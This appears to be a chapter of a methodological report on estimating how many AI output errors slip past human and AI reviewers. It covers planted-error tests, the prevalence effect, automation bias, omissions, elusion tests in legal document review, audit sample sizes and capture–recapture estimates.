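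Planted errors can be too easy to catch when the altered passage contradicts the rest of the document, or when the evaluator chooses mistakes that are simple to invent and verify. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that the experts couldn't verify from the video itself. This made the test fairer to the experts but may have made it easier than real review. One video placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI system flagged the error, but all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. If an AI system makes many errors like this, a test without them will overestimate the catch rate. A test can also underestimate the catch rate if an evaluator who wants to make a point plants errors that are subtler than anything the system produces.

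Some of the difference comes from the mix of errors, which is easy to correct for by using a separate catch rate for each type. Suppose the 50 planted errors are 25 errors of commission, of which reviewers catch 20, and 25 omissions, of which they catch 10. The overall catch rate is 60%, as before, but the 24 natural errors they found are 8 errors of commission and 16 omissions. Dividing 8 by 80% gives 10 errors of commission, and dividing 16 by 40% gives 40 omissions. That makes about 50 natural errors in total, so about 26 remain, compared with the 16 we get from the overall rate.

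The severity of errors can affect how many reviewers catch as much as the kind of error does. In the EduPanel study, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four. If 80% of a system's real errors were off by two points, 15% by three and 5% by four, the same experts would catch about 32% of them, well below the 44% they caught in the test.

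Correcting for the mix of errors doesn't help if planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones of the same kind and severity. To test for this, experts first check a sample of untouched outputs thoroughly for natural errors, without telling the reviewers what they find. The reviewers then receive those outputs in the same queue as the ones with planted errors, and the evaluator compares the catch rates for natural and planted errors.

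Comparing the catch rates for planted and natural errors takes a large sample. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and 25 of 50 natural ones, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about ±19 points. The two kinds of error could be equally hard to catch, or the planted ones could be much easier. With 400 of each, the interval shrinks to about ±7 points. Finding 400 natural errors may take more work than the planted-error test was meant to save, so it makes sense to do the comparison once and then use planted errors for regular checks. If the comparison shows a clear gap, the evaluator should use the catch rate for natural errors until the planted ones are more realistic.

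Planted errors in research papers are much easier to get than natural ones, as the sizes of existing collections show. A comparison in *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) lists one collection with 79,000 artificial edits to 508 papers, while two collections of real errors have 91 errors from 83 papers and 262 from 242. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted one error in each of 713 papers. PaperAudit-Bench itself has far more than ten planted errors per paper, which is useful for comparing AI reviewers but gives them many more errors to find than they would normally meet.

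Real errors can be much harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested language models on the collection of 91 real errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about 21% of them. This result can't be compared directly with the 96% on planted errors in trial reports, because the models were older and the papers and errors were different. Even so, a model that finds 96% of planted errors may not find 96% of real ones, and checking this would require running the same model on both.

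The comparison also depends on where the natural errors come from. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI papers. Mistakes found this way could serve as the natural errors, once experts had confirmed them. However, they have already got past peer review, so they are probably harder for reviewers to catch than the average error in a new submission. If reviewers caught fewer of them than of planted errors, that wouldn't show that the planted errors were too easy.

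A cheaper check is to show a few experts a mix of outputs with planted and natural errors, point out the error in each, and ask which errors were planted. If the experts can tell, the planted errors look artificial and need more work. Even if they can't, planted errors may still be easier or harder than natural ones for a reviewer to find without help.

The evaluator can also test the estimate by having experts check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. In the worked example, about 16 errors should remain among 928 accepted outputs, so a thorough check of 300 should find about five. If the experts find 15, then probably about 46 errors remain and the reviewers caught only about a third of the natural errors (24 of 70), rather than the estimated 60%. A later section covers these audits and how to estimate the errors auditors miss by having two of them work independently.

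## What changes the share of errors reviewers catch

A planted-error test measures how well particular reviewers did on a particular queue. The same people may catch a very different share of errors a year later, or in another system's outputs. Most of the evidence on what causes these differences comes from studies in radiology, airport security and psychology laboratories, and researchers have repeated only some of those studies with language models.

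### When errors are rare

People searching for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening queue. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the queue had cancer. Fourteen radiologists shared the work, and one of them read each test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All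 six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable from the images.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, though one would expect that to make them less careful. The 30% miss rate is based on only 50 cancers, so its 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Still, a hospital that relied on the laboratory result would expect to miss 12 cancers in every 100 and might miss 30.

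*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that when targets become rare, searchers become more reluctant to report one and look at fewer objects before giving up. Greater reluctance should also reduce false alarms, which were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

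All of these experiments used images. A lawyer who looks up every citation in a database may be less affected by how rare errors are than someone who skims a clinical note for anything odd, which is more like searching an image. The closest evidence from AI-written text is Lijo's experiment, in which an AI reviewer checked more when the prompt gave a higher error rate. In the earlier example of two systems, the assumed catch rate fell from 80% to 30% when errors became five times rarer. That is much steeper than the radiologists' fall from 88% to 70% when cancers became about 50 times rarer.

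Most attempts to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that one research group tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with 102 students who searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find the other Ts without noticeably increasing false alarms. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays.

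This complicates planted-error tests, because the planted errors may raise the catch rate they are meant to measure, mainly for errors similar to the planted ones. Withholding the results from reviewers may not prevent this, since Becker and colleagues think the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. However, their added displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, far more than a well-run test would.

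When errors are rarer, a larger share of reviewers' flags are also wrong, even if the reviewers behave the same way. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, 64% of flags are correct when the raw error rate is 10%, but only 14% are when it is 1%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI citation checkers, describes this as a recurring problem. People handling a checker's flags may start to dismiss them if most are false alarms.

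### When the advice comes from an AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people correct a mistake less when they think an AI made it. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the student deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the student deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

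The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows the average gap between those marks and the deserved one, in points.

| Version | Gap when a colleague gave the 5 | Gap when an AI gave the 5 | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh: deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties (an adjusted difference of 0.30, divided by 1.38). The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%.

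When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The interval includes an effect of 0.30, so this result alone doesn't show that the label had no effect. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. On average, a little under half of the harsh error remained when the mark was labelled as a colleague's, and a little over half when it was labelled as the AI's. More than half of the lenient error remained under either label. The general reluctance to change a mark was therefore a bigger problem than the AI label. Some of that reluctance may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that they consider a student's illness, learning difficulties or home life when grading.

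The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was 0.46 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and science and mathematics teachers. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers. But some of the intervals overlap, including those for younger and older teachers, so these differences may be partly chance.

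The paper attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This explanation is weak because the teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their marks, and the paper reports that they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions.

Since the answers were already labelled, the teachers only had to count the correct ones. The experiment therefore measures how willing people are to overrule a mark, and is weak evidence of how well they find errors. It also tested the effect of attaching the label "AI" to a fixed mark, and used no language model output.

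Some evidence comes from real language-model advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, compared doctors who received erroneous recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies that the advice came from ChatGPT-4o and that only some cases contained deliberate errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that bad advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did have this baseline, and incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy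 below it. The review adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

People can also trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions less weight than they deserved. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which reports a trial of a medical chatbot, found that software could not reliably tell whether a doctor's notes came from a consultation that used the chatbot. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they caught.

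Warning reviewers about AI errors may make them more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants used a simulated classifier, and 93% of those who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, noticing at least one error is much easier than catching most of them.

### Time, expertise and loss of skill

There is less direct evidence on time pressure. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after a run of good outputs. The researchers then had 36 people do programming tasks with an AI agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a defect that the automated checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures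 but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect however long they spent on them, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. But in the mammography experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The trade publication DHInsights reports that doctors seemed no better than lay people at noticing an AI's misclassifications, though this compares separate experiments. It is therefore better to measure the share of errors each group of reviewers catches than to infer it from their years of experience.

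Reviewers may also lose skill as they use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies performed without AI help. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of them before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. If the same share of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' catch rate fell by about a fifth of its earlier level. But this was a single before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. For language models, the evidence here is only anecdotal. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

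### Why omissions are hard to catch

As Williams argues, nothing in an output points to what it leaves out, so finding an omission may mean redoing the work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this difficulty in AI judges, which are language models that check other models' work. They corrected clinical notes to match the consultation transcripts, then made flawed copies with one error each. In the main test, 293 copies lacked a fact and 202 had a fact added or altered. Eight versions of a judge read the transcripts and scored the notes. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the flawed copy below the corrected note in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%).

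In practice, a judge is given only one note, with no intact copy for comparison. One version of the judge, which the researchers had told to look for missing information too, flagged 40% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the intact ones. By the formula for residual odds, discarding every flagged note would lower the odds of an omission by only about 12%, and it would remove about a third of the intact notes.

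Changing the wording and taking several votes didn't make detection useful. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better. With a single prompt, this caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. A multi-step version caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both methods did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, and the researchers chose the thresholds for both after seeing the data. The study comes from Composo, the company behind the scribe audit.

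Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues point to the study of AI-drafted patient messages, in which physicians caught omissions and objective errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each. However, that study had only four errors. A doctor may also notice from a patient's message that the reply lacks an urgent warning, whereas a note that omits one fact from a long consultation can look complete.

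### When reviewers share blind spots

Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 50 easy to spot and 50 hard. A reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. This leaves 40 errors, of which 35 are hard. A second reviewer with the same catch rates for each type would catch only 15 of those 40, or 37.5%, leaving 25. Someone who assumed that each reviewer independently catches 60% would expect only 16 to remain.

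In general, if d₁ and d₂ are the two reviewers' average catch rates, and they work independently on any given error,

share missed by both = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two reviewers tend to find the same errors easy or hard. Here it is 0.09, which accounts for the extra nine errors. If the second reviewer instead caught 30% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, the covariance would be −0.09 and only seven errors would remain. So a second reviewer with different strengths can be much more useful than one with the same strengths, even if both have the same overall catch rate.

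A system may also make the kinds of errors its reviewers are worst at catching. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent writing and citations can hide a language model's factual errors from human evaluators. *HALLMARK* found that AI citation checkers did much worse on references from after their training data ended. A writing model trained on data from the same period may have just as little information about those references, so it may get them wrong and the checker may miss the errors.

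People don't always allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. If the AI and the radiologist both misread the same faint shadow, their agreement will seem more reassuring than it should.

A second model can still help a lot. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a Swedish trial randomised about 106,000 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to AI-supported reading. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. But a second opinion raises the catch rate only if reviewers act on it when it is right. When physicians worked through diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4, they scored 76%, against 74% without it,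 even though the model alone scored 92%.

### Carrying a catch rate to another setting

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much oversight research uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A catch rate from such a study is more useful to others if the evaluator records the conditions that could have changed it.

| Condition | Evidence with language models | What to record |
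| --- | --- | --- |
| How common errors are | An AI reviewer only; the experiments on people used images | Error rates in the test and in normal work; false-rejection rate |
| Deference to AI | Doctors given ChatGPT-4o advice with deliberate errors | What reviewers knew about the source; whether they formed their own view first |
| Time and workload | Interviews with AI users | Time per output; length of session; which checks reviewers ran |
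| Expertise | Doctors misled despite training in AI literacy | Specialism and training; results for each reviewer |
| Type of error | AI judges of clinical notes; programmers using an agent | Catch rates by type and severity; access to sources |
| Loss of skill | Users' own impressions | Date of the test; how long reviewers have used the system |
| Shared blind spots | AI citation checkers | Which errors each person or model caught, as well as how many |

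Suppose reviewers caught 80% of errors in a test where 20% of outputs were wrong, and an organisation wants to apply that figure to a system with a raw error rate of 2%. No general formula exists for converting it, but the mammography result can serve as a stress test. Radiologists' miss rate was 2.5 times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory. The same increase here would raise the reviewers' miss rate from 20% to 50%. If they also rejected 5% of correct outputs, the residual error rate would be about 1.1% instead of 0.4%. An organisation that could not accept 1.1% should run a new planted-error test at the lower error rate before relying on the old result.

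## Auditing the outputs that reviewers accepted

An audit measures the residual error rate more directly than a planted-error test does. The evaluator draws a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, and auditors check each one more thoroughly than the reviewers did. The share they find wrong is the estimated residual error rate.

### Designing the audit

Auditors should sample from all outputs that went into use, in their final form, including those that skipped human review. Suppose software automatically files 40% of a hospital's AI-drafted notes because the model's reported confidence was high, and clinicians sign the other 60%. If 4% of the automatically filed notes and 1% of the signed notes are wrong, the error rate among all notes in use is 2.2%, but auditors who sampled only signed notes would report 1%.

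Software should pick the outputs to audit at random after sign-off, so that reviewers can't take extra care with the ones auditors will see. Auditors should also keep outputs that are hard to check in the sample. Suppose they draw 300 AI-written notes, find errors in seven, and can't check 15 others because the source recordings are missing. The share of wrong notes in the sample could be anywhere from 2.3% (7/300) to 7.3% (22/300). Replacing the 15 with notes that are easier to check would hide this uncertainty.

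Auditors are stricter than reviewers in that they check every claim, with more time, the original sources and ideally more expertise. They should use the same definition of an error that was used to measure the raw rate.

Auditors shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict, comments or edits. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that estimates of how much a review found are valid only if the people checking it judge independently. Even then, auditors who know that every output has already passed may expect few errors and look less carefully. The evaluator can prevent this by mixing in some rejected outputs without labelling them. The auditors' verdicts on those also show how many correct outputs the reviewers rejected.

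Suppose auditors check 300 of the 20,000 notes that a hospital accepted last month and find seven wrong. The estimated residual error rate is 2.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 4.7%. For the whole month, that means about 470 wrong notes, with an interval of about 190 to 950.

The interval can be narrower if the sample is a large part of the batch, since auditors who checked all 20,000 notes would know that month's rate exactly. The ordinary interval is still right for predicting next month's rate, because even a complete check of old notes leaves some uncertainty about new ones.

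### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued about a similar audit for over a decade. In US litigation, each side has to search its own files and hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. When there are millions of documents, software ranks them by likely relevance and people read only those near the top. To check for missed documents, lawyers read a random sample of the unread ones. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that the test is popular partly because relevant documents are often so rare that a sample of the whole collection would have to be very large.

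In this setting, reviewers look for relevant documents instead of errors. The discarded pile corresponds to accepted AI outputs because both contain items in which the first review found nothing. The elusion rate corresponds to the residual error rate, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, corresponds to the catch rate.

Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low. In *TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026), a study of bugs in the software that prepares AI models to run on hardware, language models screened 7,509 public bug reports and security records and discarded 6,729. Two people independently checked a random 600 of the discarded records, without seeing the models' decisions, and found four that should have been kept. The elusion rate was only 0.7%, but this implies that the models discarded about 45 relevant reports in total (interval 14 to 111).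 The study ended up with 264 relevant reports from the records the models kept, so the screening missed about 15% of all relevant reports (interval 5% to 30%).

Another problem is that lawyers' elusion tests often sample only the discarded documents that the software ranked too low for anyone to read. These tests leave out the documents that a reviewer read and marked irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents.

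| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample checked | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A test of only the unread documents finds that 2% of them, or 80,000, are relevant. If the reviewers' decisions were all correct, recall would be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But the other two samples show that reviewers marked 300,000 relevant documents as irrelevant and 25,000 irrelevant ones as relevant, so recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

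Something similar happened in a study the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a team of 24 people used ranking software to review 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Their elusion test found no relevant documents in the unread pile, which implied 100% recall. An expert then checked a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had treated them. By his judgments, the team had found only 64% of the relevant documents. The elusion test missed the problem because the reviewers had read the missing documents and marked them irrelevant. The software also learned from those wrong labels, so it may have ranked similar documents lower.

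O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the two kinds of check in an Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurer. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten broad topics with each of two software tools. For one of the tools, the researchers estimated recall both from an elusion test and from a blind sample that included the documents reviewers had read. The elusion test gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates. ACEDS lists five of the comparisons, in which the recall estimate fell from 94% to 65%, 91% to 55%, 89% to 69%, 67% to 42% and 40% to 24% when the blind sample replaced the elusion test. Two of the researchers had developed the rival tool, so they had an interest in the other one doing badly. However, the Redgrave study independently found the same kind of gap.

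An order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (N.D. Ill. 2018) sets out a better procedure. The party draws 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read. It mixes them together, and a lawyer who knows the case judges the relevance of each document without knowing which group it came from. The party then multiplies the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of the group the sample came from, as in the table above. Under the order, estimated recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the other side already has.

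According to ACEDS, courts in two later cases, one over sexual assaults in Uber rides and the other over insulin prices, also refused to accept an elusion test alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law-journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends a single sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods. Several of the article's authors are from the software company Relativity.

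Auditors also need a sample of rejected outputs to measure the catch rate for AI outputs in the same way, because they can't work it out from the residual rate alone. System A's residual rate was 2.3% after reviewers caught 80% of its errors, but a system with a raw error rate of 2.3% would have the same residual rate if its reviewers accepted every output without reading it.

### When auditors find no errors

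The residual error rate can be above zero even if an audit finds no errors. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. This limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 300 outputs without an error, the residual rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would produce 300 correct outputs in a row about one time in 20.

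The table shows how many independent outputs auditors need to check. The first two sample-size columns are for showing, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than the target. The last column is for estimating an error rate of that size to within half its value, for example 1% ± 0.5 percentage points.

| Target rate | If auditors find no errors | If auditors find one error | To estimate the rate to within half its value |
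| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | about 290 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 1,520 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 15,350 |

Lowering the target error rate tenfold means checking about ten times as many outputs. If an expert takes 20 minutes per output, checking 299 takes about 100 hours and checking 2,995 takes about 1,000 hours. Few organisations can show a residual error rate below 0.1% this way for long documents, although they may be able to for short claims.

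With the smallest sample size, a system that meets the target can still often fail the audit. If the target is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 will contain no errors, and so pass, only about 22% of the time. Even a system with a true rate of 0.1% will fail about a quarter of the time. An organisation that expects some errors should plan for a larger sample and allow a few errors in it.

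Before the audit starts, evaluators should set the sample size and the number of errors allowed. If an organisation that fails the first audit can draw another 299 outputs and report only the second result, a system with a true error rate of 1% has nearly a 10% chance of passing instead of 5%. If auditors want to extend a sample, they should count the errors in both parts and use a pass rule that accounts for testing twice.

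Li and colleagues wanted to show that at least 95% of the discarded records were correctly discarded. They set the pass mark in advance at no more than 21 mistakes in 600 records, and calculated that they would have about an 81% chance of passing if the true figure was 97%. They drew the 600 records in three samples of 200, which contained zero, three and one mistakes. If they had stopped after the first sample, they would have seen no mistakes, but the upper limit on the error rate, by the rule of three, would still have been 1.5%, or about 100 missed records.

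### Errors that occur in groups

The rule of three assumes that the outputs are independent. In practice, errors may occur together because outputs share a template, a source document or a patient file. Suppose auditors save time by taking 30 patient folders and checking ten notes in each. If the correlation between errors in the same folder is 0.3, the formula used earlier for repeated runs of the same request gives the number of independent notes that the 300 are worth:

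effective sample = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 300/3.7, or about 81

If all 300 notes are correct, the rule of three now gives an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7%, instead of 1%. Auditors would need to check about 1,110 notes in groups of ten to bring the bound back to 1%. If the notes in each folder were always all right or all wrong, the 300 notes would give only as much information as 30 independent notes, and the bound would be 10%.

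Auditors who find no errors can't tell whether errors cluster, so the evaluator has to get the correlation from another source. The evaluator might estimate it from the raw outputs, where errors are more common, although review may change how errors cluster. If there are no data, it makes sense to try several values. Here, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

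Auditors can avoid most of this loss by drawing notes individually. If the hospital has 20,000 notes in 2,000 folders, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 20 pairs from the same folder. With a correlation of 0.3, the sample gives about as much information as 288 independent notes. However, auditors have to open nearly 300 folders instead of 30.

Drawing outputs individually doesn't protect against a change in a shared source after the audit. If one template produces 5% of a hospital's notes and an update gives it the wrong unit for a drug, the residual error rate could rise by up to five percentage points overnight, even if last month's audit found no errors.

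### Checking more of the suspicious outputs

If auditors have some idea which accepted outputs are likely to be wrong, they can check more of those. They then have to weight the results, as with the requests about drug doses in the section on raw error. A 2026 study of cardiology guidelines shows how much this can matter, but its filter was automated and its auditor was a human expert, so its results don't show how many errors human reviewers let through.

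Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European heart guidelines without consulting them. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. When GPT-4.1-mini flagged a claim as contradicting a passage, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four methods of retrieving passages, checking 1,920 answers in total.

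The audit estimated how many wrong claims got through, using 300 claims that the smaller model had accepted. GPT-5.4 also judged these claims, agreeing on 289 and disputing 11. A practising internist then checked all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the undisputed ones, without seeing either model's verdict.

| Accepted claims | Share of the 300 | Checked by the expert | Wrong | Error rate |
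| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undisputed | 96.3% | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Disputed by the second model | 3.7% | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |

The expert found five of the 100 claims wrong, but 5% is not the error rate among accepted claims. Disputed claims were 11% of the expert's sample and only 3.7% of the 300, and they were wrong about 12 times as often. Weighting each group by its share gives

0.963 × 2.2% + 0.037 × 27.3% = 3.2%

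Each of the two errors among undisputed claims represents about three errors, while each of the three among disputed claims counts once, so about 9.5 of the 300 claims are wrong, or 3.2%. The paper warns that simple pooling would overstate the error rate roughly threefold, but by its own figures the pooled rate of 5% is only about 1.6 times as high.

Masimov and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7% by repeatedly resampling the expert's verdicts, a method that tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are so few errors. Combining the paper's separate intervals for the two groups gives roughly 1.4% to 8.6%. Two of the five errors were the same mistake in different answers, a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline has 170. Neither interval allows for this clustering.

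The audit also makes the filter look much less effective than the paper's headline result does. The paper reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only claims that the smaller model was still flagging at the end and omits wrong claims it had accepted. The model accepted 14,274 claims, or about seven per answer. If 3.2% of these were wrong and the errors were independent, about one answer in five would contain at least one wrong claim.

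The same figures give a rough estimate of the share of errors the smaller model caught on its first pass. It flagged 606 claims, of which 284 were genuine errors. If 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, it missed about 452 errors and caught about 39% of the total, though the paper's interval for missed errors allows a catch rate anywhere from 23% to 75%. About 4.9% of claims were wrong before filtering, and discarding every flagged claim would have lowered that rate only to 3.2%.

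Disagreement between two models still helps auditors decide what to check. The 11 disputed claims contained about a third of the estimated errors in the 300 claims. But auditors who checked only disputed claims would miss the other two-thirds, which were in claims that both models had accepted.

### Errors that auditors miss

Auditors make mistakes too. In the Redgrave study, the expert whose verdicts served as the reference originally judged 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents relevant. The researchers later showed him an AI model's reasoning on 151 close calls that he had marked irrelevant. He changed 10 to relevant and 6 to borderline. If the 10 changes to relevant were right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

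It isn't certain that the expert's changed verdicts were right. Cameron points out that nobody showed him arguments against the documents he had marked relevant, and no second expert judged whether the AI's reasoning was correct or just persuasive. Auditors should therefore record their own verdicts before seeing a model's, and a different expert should settle any changes.

Imperfect auditors may be good enough for comparing two review methods. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) argues that independent judgements of a well-designed random sample allow a fair comparison even if some of the judgements are wrong. But the estimated residual rate will be too low if auditors miss errors and raise no false alarms. If auditors catch 88% of errors, the 300 notes in which they found seven probably contain about eight, and the estimated residual rate rises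 from 2.3% to about 2.7%. An evaluator can estimate the auditors' catch rate by planting errors, or apply the correction for an imperfect grader if the auditors also raise false alarms.

Another way to estimate how many errors auditors miss is to have two of them check the same outputs separately and measure how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

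Suppose two auditors check the same 1,000 accepted outputs, each of which contains at most one error. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. Between them, they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If the second auditor also caught 60% of all the errors, the 15 errors on the second list came from a total of 25. In general:

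estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second / errors found by both = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

About two errors remain that neither auditor found, which raises the estimated residual rate from the 2.3% they observed to 2.5%. The second auditor alone would have given an estimate of 1.5%.

The simple formula tends to be too high when the numbers are small, and it fails completely if the lists don't overlap, because it divides by zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

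estimated total = (20 + 1)(15 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 24.8

The correction makes little difference here, but it matters in smaller audits. If one auditor found four errors and the other found three, with one in common, the simple formula would give 12 and Chapman's would give 9. With no errors in common, Chapman's formula would give 19, but this estimate means very little because one shared error would have more than halved it. Even in the larger example, a 95% interval for the total number of errors runs from about 23 to 32. Sampling adds further uncertainty. With 25 errors in 1,000 outputs, the interval for the residual rate is about 1.6% to 3.7% even if auditors miss nothing.

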